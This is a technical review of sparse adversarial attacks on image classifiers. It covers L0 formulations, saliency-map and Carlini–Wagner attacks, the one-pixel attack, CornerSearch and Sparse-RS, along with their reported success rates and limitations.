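# Sparse adversarial attacks: non-Lipschitz regularisation and other sparsity-promoting formulations

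## What a sparse adversarial attack is and why it is hard to compute

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it correctly. To attack an image classifier, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong class. The best-known attacks are dense, meaning that they change almost every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse adversarial attack changes very few positions, sometimes only one, but may change each one greatly, for example from black to white. The positions where δ is nonzero are called its support.

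Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker uses the model's gradients, which measure how fast its outputs change with each input value. A black-box attacker sends images to the model and sees only the outputs. Researchers who want a worst-case estimate usually give the attacker the gradients, as Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) do in *σ-zero*. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one. The targeted problem is at least as hard, because every perturbation that solves it also solves the untargeted problem.

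### Why researchers study sparse changes

Robustness to dense changes carries over poorly to sparse ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value at once. It classified 92.44% of unaltered test images correctly, and 67.31% under AutoAttack, the standard set of dense attacks. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked what appears to be the same network (the architecture, training method and clean accuracy all match), but allowed the attacker to recolour any 20 of the 1,024 pixels, and accuracy fell to 5.9%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a newer search that reduced accuracy to between 3.1% and 8.5% on five networks trained to withstand dense changes of this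 kind.

These figures show that a model can score well on the dense test and still fail almost completely on the sparse one, so anyone who cares about both has to run both. They do not show that sparse attacks are more efficient, because the two allowances differ in size. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, whereas freely recolouring 20 pixels can produce one of length about 7.7.

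Sparse changes also resemble some things that happen to real images. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, but do not measure these cases. Dead pixels appear wherever the screen fails, while an attacker chooses the most harmful positions, and a sticker covers one connected patch instead of scattered points. If no change to any 20 pixels can alter the model's answer, then 20 dead pixels cannot either. However, a model that fails under a 20-pixel attack may be unharmed by 20 dead pixels at random positions.

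Sparse attacks can also help identify which inputs a model relies on. Cinà and colleagues suggest that the few values a sparse attack changes are the ones to which the decision is most sensitive. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats the same problem as a way to explain a decision, by finding the fewest input values that would have to change for the model to decide differently. However, several supports may be equally small, and an attack can use colours that no photograph would contain at that spot. The support therefore shows where changing the input easily alters the decision, which need not be the evidence the model uses on ordinary images.

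### Three ways to pose the problem

The image x is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of non-zero positions in the perturbation δ. This count is usually called the ℓ0 norm, though it is not a true norm because doubling δ does not double it. The altered image must also be valid, so 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 at every position. Sparse attacks often reach this limit, since a value of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

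The most direct question is how few changes suffice. This is the minimum-count form, the one from which Cinà and colleagues start:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here f gives the class that the model predicts, and y is the correct class. A targeted attack instead requires f(x + δ) = t for a chosen class t. This form is useful for measuring how fragile each image is. One run also gives the success rate for any limit on the number of changes, by counting how many of the perturbations found are within that limit.

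Someone who compares models or defences more often fixes the attacker's allowance k beforehand and asks which models survive it. Zhong and Liu use this budget form:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The loss L grows as the model does worse on the correct class. A budget attack's objective does not reward using fewer than k changes, so the attack may not stop at the smallest perturbation that works.

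The penalised form charges a price λ for every change:

minimise λ‖δ‖₀ − L(x + δ, y) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

People rarely have a reason to care about a particular λ, but this form suits algorithms because it combines the count and the loss into one objective that a descent method can work on. Cinà and colleagues rewrite their problem this way, with a smooth replacement for the count, before they solve it. Raising λ gives sparser solutions, but it may skip some counts. Suppose the highest loss an attacker can reach is 0 with no change, 0.1 with one and 2 with two. One change beats none only if λ is below 0.1 and beats two only if λ is above 1.9, so no value of λ produces exactly one change.

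Any of the three forms can also include a magnitude cap ε, the largest change allowed to a single position. Zhong and Liu point out that without this cap, a person can usually see the altered pixels, even though there are few of them.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Most attacks replace the ℓ0 count with something more tractable. The usual candidates are the ℓp penalty, the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ with p between 0 and 1; the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the |δᵢ|; and the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length. Two small perturbations show how they differ, one that changes a single position by 0.6 and one that changes four positions by 0.3 each.

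| Measure | One change of 0.6 | Four changes of 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 count | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ℓp penalty, p = 1/2 | 0.77 | 2.19 | 2.83 |
| ℓ1 norm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The ℓ2 norm does not distinguish the two. The others are larger for the spread-out version, by a factor that grows as p falls. Spreading a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length evenly over n positions, instead of concentrating it in one, multiplies the sum of the p-th powers by n^(1 − p/2), which tends to n, the number of changed positions, as p goes to 0.

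The ℓ1 norm's preference for sparsity is weaker than the table may suggest. Four changes of 0.15 have the same ℓ1 norm as one change of 0.6, whereas their half-power penalty is twice as large (1.55 against 0.77). A limit on the ℓ1 norm therefore does not force sparsity. Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to withstand perturbations of ℓ1 norm up to 12. A perturbation of that size can change all 3,072 values in an image by 1/256 each, about one grey level. The ℓ1 norm is still the closest convex approximation to the count of changed values, and the test results partly reflect this. Those networks kept about 17% accuracy against 20 changed pixels, while networks trained against dense ℓ∞ perturbations, which limit the size of each change but not the number of changes, kept between 5.3% and 6.7%.

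The sparsity of an attack depends on the optimisation algorithm as well as the norm, and which of two attacks counts as sparser can depend on how sparsity is measured. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares ℓ1-APGD, a projected-gradient attack under an ℓ1 budget, with a Frank–Wolfe attack under a norm with p = 1.01. By the ℓ0 count, ℓ1-APGD was less sparse on most models, although its lower p would suggest that it should be at least as sparse. Another sparsity measure ranked ℓ1-APGD as the sparser attack.

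### Why the fewest changes are hard to find

Gradient methods need a slope to follow, but the derivative of the ℓ0 count is zero wherever it exists. If a single change shrinks from 0.6 to 0.001, the count stays at 1, and it drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. The ℓ1 norm has a slope of 1 at every nonzero size. The half-power penalty has slope 1/(2√|δᵢ|), which is 0.65 at a change of 0.6, 5 at a change of 0.01, and grows without bound as the change approaches zero. This unbounded slope makes the penalty non-Lipschitz and lets it drive small changes to exactly zero. However, the penalty is not convex, so a descent method may settle in a local minimum.

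The budget form keeps the true count of changed pixels, but its feasible set is not convex. For example, if two perturbations each change a different single pixel, their average changes two pixels and exceeds a budget of one. Standard attacks take a gradient step and then return to the nearest allowed point, and on a non-convex set this return can undo most of the step.

The gradient is also unreliable for predicting the effect of a large change to one pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the straight-line prediction for a full pixel change at λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is here a property of the network that limits how quickly the gradient varies. The error shrinks with the step size, so it is less of a problem for dense attacks, which take small steps, than for sparse ones. The paper also compares the predicted and actual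 effects of adding a pixel during a search. Their correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Gradients still carry some information in other ways, but their magnitudes are a poor guide to which pixel will help most.

Instead of using gradients, one could try every support, meaning every set of pixels to change. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, as Deng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *FocusBranch*. A CIFAR-10 image, with 1,024 pixels, has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. For each set, one would still have to choose the pixel values.

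For a linear classifier, the large number of possible combinations is not an obstacle, because each input contributes to the score separately. Suppose the classification stays the same as long as the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1 is positive, and start at x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), where the score is 2.4. Moving x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 1.5, moving x₂ to 1 lowers it by 1.0, and moving x₃ to 0 lowers it by 0.9. The largest reduction is not enough to change the classification, but the two largest total 2.5, which is enough. Sorting the reductions therefore finds the smallest set of changes without a search through the combinations.

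A single hidden unit is enough to make this fail. Suppose the score is 2 − 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the starting point is x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the gradient is zero. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the score at 2, but raising both lowers it to −1. Examining the inputs one at a time would not reveal this pair, and a deep network contains many such interactions.

Barceló and colleagues prove this contrast for models with two classes and inputs that are 0 or 1. They ask whether flipping at most k inputs can change a model's output. For a linear classifier, an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. For networks with ReLU units, the max(0, ·) of the example, the question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases, and finding one would settle the P versus NP problem. Cinà and colleagues state that minimising the ℓ0 count is NP-hard, citing a 1997 result by Davis, Mallat and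 Avellaneda on approximating a signal with few building blocks. Both are worst-case results about families of problems, so they don't show that the problem is hard for a particular trained classifier and photograph, but they do explain why no attack is guaranteed to find the minimum.

If an attack succeeds by changing seven pixels, the minimum is at most seven. Proving that the minimum is more than five requires ruling out every set of five pixels. Deng and colleagues built a verifier to do this. It bounds the network's output over large groups of pixel sets at once and splits a group only when the bound is inconclusive. With a budget of five pixels, on small classifiers for three standard image sets, it completed the proof for 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, taking 75 and 151 seconds on average. The best earlier verifier completed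 42.5% and 61.4%. For larger budgets and networks, researchers mostly have to rely on attacks, which give only an upper bound on the minimum.

### Counting changes and scoring attacks

Changes to a colour image can be counted by entry or by pixel. An entry is one colour channel of one pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 entries. Cinà and colleagues count entries, while Zhong and Liu count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes.

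The entry count and the pixel count can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. For example, if one attack turns two black pixels white and another alters only the red channel of four pixels, the first changes 6 entries in 2 pixels and the second changes 4 entries in 4 pixels, so the first is sparser only by pixel count. With three channels, the entry count lies between one and three times the pixel count. A perturbation that changes 24 entries can therefore touch between 8 and 24 pixels, and penalising the entry count does not favour perturbations that concentrate their changes in fewer pixels. On greyscale images the two counts are equal.

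The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example, often within a stated ℓ0 count k. The median count is the middle value of the ℓ0 counts over the test images. Cinà and colleagues record each failure as infinity, so an attack cannot lower its median by failing on the hard images. One older attack in their tests failed on more than half of the images, so its median was infinite.

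Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and during the attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Robust accuracy is not always 100% minus the success rate, because success rates are counted in different ways. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify four fifths of those, robust accuracy is 18%. The success rate is 80% if only the correctly classified images are attacked, and 82% if the model's original errors are counted as successes with zero changes, as Cinà and colleagues do.

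Running time varies widely between attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same graphics card, the faster version of Zhong and Liu's attack took 42 minutes, while an older projected-gradient attack took 750. Times from different hardware are not comparable, so researchers also count passes through the network, but they count them differently. Cinà and colleagues count a forward and a backward pass as one query each, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes. A thousand steps with one forward and one backward pass each would therefore count as 2,000 under the first convention and 3,000 under the second.

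## Saliency-based attacks: choosing pixels by their gradients

An attack can avoid searching through every set of pixels by using the gradient to rank pixels and changing the most promising ones first. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced one such attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a white-box, targeted attack that starts with the original image and changes pixels two at a time. The ℓ0 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead starts with every pixel available to change and excludes pixels one at a time.

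### The saliency score

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. JSMA uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's output Fⱼ with respect to every input feature xᵢ. For a target class t, two numbers per feature matter:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

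Here aᵢ is the rate at which the target's output rises as feature i rises, and bᵢ is the same rate for all the other classes combined. The saliency score is aᵢ·|bᵢ| if raising the feature increases the target's output and decreases the total output of the other classes (aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0), and zero otherwise. A second version of the score, with the signs reversed, finds features to decrease.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels pass both tests, so they score pairs instead. They add the two a values and the two b values, and require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative. A pixel that narrowly fails a test can then still be chosen if the other pixel in the pair makes up the difference. The table below has three features, all starting at 0, and two classes. The numbers in its first two rows come from Papernot and colleagues' own example of this.

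| Feature | a (target class) | b (current class) | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| x₃ | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The pair x₁ and x₂ scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55, x₁ and x₃ score 7 × 1.9 = 13.3, and x₂ and x₃ score 1.5 × 8 = 12. JSMA therefore raises x₁ and x₂ to 1. If the derivatives are constant and the current class leads by 10, the target gains 4.5 and the current class loses 5.9, so the target wins by 0.4. Neither other pair would have closed the gap. An attack that scored features individually would have raised x₃, cut the lead to 6, and then stopped because no other feature qualified.

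The score is still a rough guide. With two classes, the outcome depends on the target's gain plus the other class's loss, but the score multiplies them. A feature with a = 6 and b = −1 closes the gap between the classes by 7 and scores 6, while one with a = 3 and b = −3 closes it by 6 and scores 9. With more classes, b also includes classes that the model has no chance of predicting. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, JSMA would not change a pixel that raises the target by 10 and the least likely class by 15. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) gives unlikely classes less weight in the score and reports that this speeds up convergence.

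The scores also depend on whether F stands for the logits or the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used derivatives of the logits because the softmax function produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. Probabilities sum to 1, so bᵢ would always equal −aᵢ and a pair's score would be the square of its summed target derivatives. The best pair would then be the two features with the largest target derivatives. Proximal attacks take a gradient step and then set small entries to zero, so their first step from a zero perturbation similarly selects features by gradient size.

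### The loop and the MNIST experiment

Each round of JSMA computes the Jacobian at the current image, since the derivatives change as the image changes. It then scores all pairs of available pixels, sets the best pair to the maximum value of 1, removes those two pixels from the available set, and checks the predicted class. The attack stops when the model predicts the target class, the number of changed pixels reaches its limit, or no available pixels remain.

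Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels, which at two pixels per round means 112 of the 784. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each took less than a second.

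Lowering pixel values instead of raising them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this leaves the network with less information for recognising another digit. Another, simpler reason may be that most pixels in these images are already black, so the attack has few left to lower. The hardest target digits were 1 and 7.

They also asked 349 people to identify original and altered digits. People correctly identified 95.3% of the original digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed (the same 112-pixel limit), and 71% of those with more changed. Most of the altered digits were therefore still readable, although the changes were often visible as bright specks.

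### Why the search is expensive and cannot be undone

Scoring all pairs of d features means considering d(d − 1)/2 combinations in every round. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, and a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 entries, has 4.7 million. The ImageNet photographs used by Carlini and Wagner, at 299 × 299 pixels with three channels, have about 36 billion. That is about 117,000 times as many pairs as an MNIST image, for only 342 times as many entries. Larger groups would produce even more combinations, since even an MNIST image has 80 million sets of three pixels.

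Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) saw this growth when they compared JSMA's running time with that of SparseFool, their attack based on the ℓ1 norm. JSMA took 4.7 times as long on MNIST and 15.5 times as long on CIFAR-10, and they did not try it on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner did not run it on ImageNet either, and recorded it as failing on every image. Scoring single pixels instead of pairs would have been feasible, but Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA's success then "falls off dramatically". The version based on probabilities could in principle have avoided the search over pairs, because sorting the derivatives is enough to find the best pair.

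JSMA is also greedy. Papernot and colleagues describe it as a best-first search without backtracking. Once the attack has raised a pixel to 1, it never restores the original value, even if later changes make this one unnecessary. The first choices depend on gradients at the original image, which may poorly predict the network's behaviour after dozens of large changes.

Greedy addition can change more features than necessary, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the target class's score must gain 5.5 on the current class's, and three features, each with a maximum value of 1, contribute at constant rates of 8, 3 and 3 per unit. The first starts at 0.875, so it can rise by only 0.125 and contribute 1. The other two start at 0 and can contribute 3 each, which is enough without the first. An attack that always adds the feature with the steepest gradient starts with the first one, gains 1, and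 still needs both of the others, so it changes three features instead of two. The saliency score has the same weakness, because it uses a feature's gradient without accounting for how much the feature can still change.

Scoring pairs does not capture interactions between pixels either, because JSMA adds their separate derivatives. It would therefore miss the pair in the earlier hidden-unit example, where both derivatives are zero at the start.

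### The Carlini–Wagner attack: starting from every pixel

The Carlini and Wagner ℓ0 attack repeatedly solves an easier problem, in which the size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm and the gradient is therefore useful:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, largest non-target logit − target logit)

The second term, evaluated at x + δ, falls to zero when the target's logit reaches the highest of the others. The constant c sets how heavily the attack weights success relative to the size of the perturbation. The attack starts with c at about 10⁻⁴ and doubles it until it finds a perturbation that works, or stops when c passes about 10¹⁰. To keep the image valid, it writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w instead.

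The first solution may change nearly every pixel. For each pixel, the attack multiplies the change by the gradient of the second term, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to the result. The attack then freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and solves the ℓ2 problem again over the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, and keeps the last perturbation that succeeded. Each solve starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps. Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, but the resulting perturbations changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

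Backward elimination solves the linear example correctly. The shortest perturbation that succeeds changes the three features by 0.125, 0.75 and 0.75, which contribute 1, 2.25 and 2.25. The attack freezes the first feature, which contributes least, and changing the other two by 0.92 each still succeeds. If it froze either of those as well, the last feature could contribute only 3, which is not enough, so the attack stops at two changed features, the fewest possible.

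However, elimination is also greedy. If the first feature starts at 0.75, it can contribute 2 instead of 1. The shortest perturbation then changes the three features by 0.25, 0.58 and 0.58, which contribute 2, 1.75 and 1.75. The attack freezes the second or third feature, but the remaining two can contribute only 5 in total, so it fails and returns all three changes. Carlini and Wagner call the final set of pixels minimal but possibly not minimum, meaning that no pixel can be removed from it, though a smaller set may exist. In this example the set is not even minimal, because the attack could still succeed without changing the first feature.

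### How the two attacks compare

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also ran their own attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean number of changes when they chose the target class at random.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA with logits | 56 | 58 | not run |
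| JSMA with probabilities | 45 | 110 | not run |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image where Carlini and Wagner ran it. Elimination needed about a third as many changes as the better version of JSMA on MNIST, and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. The MNIST comparison is cleaner because JSMA treats colour channels separately while Carlini and Wagner normally count pixels, and the two counts agree on greyscale images. However, their ℓ0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA.

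JSMA's 45 to 56 changes on MNIST are consistent with the average of 32 in the original experiment. Papernot and colleagues used a different network and excluded from their average the attempts that would have needed more than 112 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner set no limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review with its own tests, found that JSMA with probabilities averaged 34.8 changes on MNIST and 93.1 on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images of the same size. The count therefore depends heavily on the task as well as on image size.

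The choice between logits and probabilities had a larger effect on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and others had proposed. This defence trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network, which makes the new network's logits very large. The softmax function then gives almost all the probability to one class, and its gradients round to zero. JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell to 0.5% against this defence.

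In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the protection was not real. They modified a standard attack by scaling down the inputs to the softmax function and making two other minor changes. The modified attack reached the chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. JSMA with logits avoids the vanishing gradients but also failed against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the larger logits magnify the flaws in the score. However, scale alone cannot be the reason, because multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves the signs and the ranking of the pairs unchanged. Their ℓ0 attack still succeeded on every image, averaging 19 changes on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10.

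A later independent test was less favourable to elimination. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, ran both attacks on networks with the same architecture, trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack changed a median of 11 pixels and JSMA changed 47, much as before. On MNIST the medians were 44 for Carlini–Wagner and 46 for JSMA, and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 87.9% of the images, against 99.6% for JSMA. The Carlini–Wagner attack is free to change every pixel in its first round, so if it finds no adversarial example at all, the ℓ2 solver must have failed before elimination began. The settings or the implementation may therefore explain part of the difference from the original results.

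By then, newer methods had overtaken both attacks. In the same test, Croce and Hein's gradient-free search needed a median of 7 pixels on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack remained a useful baseline on large images, where *AutoAdversary* (2022) still ran it but left out JSMA because of its computational demands. The saliency map has also been used to evaluate explanations. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) derives a score from it to test whether a perturbation falls on pixels that matter to the predicted class.

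## The one-pixel attack and search without gradients

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) tested the sparsest possible attack, measuring how often recolouring a single pixel changes a classifier's prediction. The black-box attack needs only the model's class probabilities, so it also works on models without gradients.

### The formulation and the search

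For a target class t, the attack solves a budget problem:

maximise Fₜ(x + δ) subject to δ changing at most one pixel and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here Fₜ is the probability of the target class. An untargeted attack can instead minimise the probability of the correct class. The attack does not cap the magnitude of the change, so the pixel may take any colour. Each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can take about 16.8 million colours, which gives about 17 billion possible perturbations, too many to try one by one.

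Su and colleagues search this space with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by combining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. With a budget of three or five pixels, the list has 15 or 25 numbers. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation it creates 400 children, each from three different candidates a, b and c picked at random:

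child = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

For example, if a = (10, 12, 120, 30, 30), b = (20, 8, 250, 100, 0) and c = (14, 12, 50, 60, 40), the child changes the pixel at (13, 10) to the colour (220, 50, 10). The search compares each child only with the existing candidate that has the same number in the list, and keeps whichever gives the target class the higher probability. As the candidates gather around a good pixel, the differences between them shrink and the steps become finer. Because each child can replace only one candidate, weaker candidates elsewhere in the image can survive, which makes the search less likely to settle on the first promising pixel.

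The formula in the paper has a plus sign between b and c, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, the average child's coordinates would be twice the average candidate's, which puts it just outside a CIFAR-10 image.

The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 it stops early once the target class has a probability above 50%. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) points out that Su and colleagues tried only one simple variant, with a fixed factor of 0.5 and no crossover (a step that mixes the numbers of a child and its rival). Their success rates are therefore a lower bound on what one-pixel attacks can achieve.

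### Success rates by dataset, network and budget

The published success rates depend on the version of the paper. Two early surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), report that the attack succeeded on 70.97% of images, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong class. The figures below come from the 2019 version, which covers both the original CIFAR-10 test set and a set from the competition site Kaggle in which many images are rotated, blurred or otherwise altered.

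| Network | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted | Original, untargeted | Original, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 4.93% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 6.00% |

The untargeted rate on the Kaggle images is the share of images for which at least one of nine targeted attacks succeeded. With three pixels, the untargeted rate rose to 86.53% and the targeted rate to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%. The untargeted rate should not fall when the attack can change more pixels, but the two results may come from different networks. According to the text, both used the all-convolutional network, but the table's caption assigns the five-pixel result to Network in Network.

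The untargeted rates are two to three times as high on the Kaggle images as on the original ones, and the targeted rates are about three to six times as high. The tests differ in several ways. The Kaggle test included images that the networks had misclassified, which probably lie close to a boundary between classes. These images cannot explain most of the gap, because the networks were 85% to 88% accurate. Even if the attack succeeded on every misclassified image, its untargeted rate on the rest would still be roughly 57% to 69%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are more accurate and confident on the original images, which contain less noise. They also changed two of the networks slightly between the tests.

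In the Kaggle experiment, Network in Network was the most accurate of the three networks, but changing one pixel fooled it most often, so accuracy alone does not predict which network is most vulnerable.

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an older network with an accuracy of 57.26%, and succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images. In successful attacks, the new class had an average probability of only 22.91%. The images were 227 × 227 pixels, with about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the search had the same limits. It averaged 25,600 queries, or about one for every two pixels, compared with 12 to 20 per pixel on CIFAR-10. The low success rate may therefore reflect a less thorough search as well as the smaller influence of one pixel in a large image.

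### Why one pixel is usually not enough

In one example from the paper, changing a single pixel in an image of a dog made the all-convolutional network assign it to each of the other nine classes, depending on the pixel and its colour, with almost 100% confidence each time. This is possible because a small change spreads as it passes through the layers. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network, sparse attacks altered 0.21% of the input values on average, but 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer.

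Such images show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. Su and colleagues write that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but in their accompanying table it succeeds on 31.4% and 35.2% of them. The same table lists an earlier local search that changed about 30 pixels and succeeded on 98%. Croce and Hein's search changed a median of two pixels on CIFAR-10, so it needed more than one pixel for at least half of the images it could fool. On larger photographs, the median was 50.

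Later summaries can omit the attack's lower success rates. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists a success rate of 42–71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this range excludes the 16% on ImageNet and all three rates on the original CIFAR-10 images.

Su and colleagues also tried recolouring pixels at random. This succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images for the all-convolutional network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. Evolutionary search therefore seems to help most where effective pixels are rare. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because they describe the random search as 100 tries per image but also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

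### CornerSearch: testing every pixel, then combining the best

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch replaces evolutionary search with a systematic test. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, with every channel either 0 or 1, and records how far each change moves the classifier towards each wrong class. A greyscale pixel has only two extremes, black and white. If any single change alters the prediction, the attack stops.

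On CIFAR-10 this first phase, which tries every pixel, takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution averaged, but it can miss an intermediate colour that works. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, it takes 401,408 queries.

If no single change succeeds, CornerSearch ranks the changes and tests random combinations of the best N. It draws the change ranked i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, the first change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last, and the top half accounts for 75% of draws. The attack starts with combinations of two pixels and gradually allows more, up to 50 on CIFAR-10.

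CornerSearch avoids two weaknesses of the saliency map attack. It measures the effect of a full-size change instead of predicting it from a gradient, and it tests each combination as a whole, so a poor first choice does not constrain later ones. But it still ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one alone. In the earlier hidden-unit example, where two inputs matter only together, neither would rank highly, so in a large image the attack would probably never try the pair.

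Croce and Hein also ran CornerSearch on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. It succeeded on 93.26% of the correctly classified images, changing a median of 50 pixels. SparseFool, the ℓ1 attack, always succeeded but changed a median of 101. CornerSearch took 953 seconds per image, compared with 17 for SparseFool.

### Sparse-RS: replacing part of the support

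Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, removed the expensive first phase. Their attack fixes the budget k and starts with k random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. It then repeats three steps:

1. Remove some of the changed pixels at random, restoring their original colours.
2. Change the same number of other pixels, giving each a random extreme colour.
3. Keep the new set if it reduces the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Otherwise return to the old set.

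The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Every candidate changes exactly k pixels, so no projection is needed to stay within the budget. The number of pixels replaced shrinks over time, from 7 or 8 to one in an untargeted ImageNet attack with k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two standard ImageNet networks. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, and counted a failed attack as having used the full limit.

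| Attack | Network | Success | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 88 | 737 |
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 150 | 1,176 |
| Untargeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 25 | 171 |
| Untargeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 100% | 49 | 359 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 4,914 | 9,895 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 6,960 | 14,470 |

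Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of the image. The means are far above the medians because a few images are much harder than the rest. A targeted attack with the same 150 pixels needed 140 to 200 times as many queries at the median.

It may seem surprising that random replacement works in an image with 50,176 pixels. Croce and colleagues explain it with a linear model of d binary features, where the attack replaces one feature at a time. If the attacker accepts any k of the m most useful features, instead of insisting on the best k, the expected number of queries is less than

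(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

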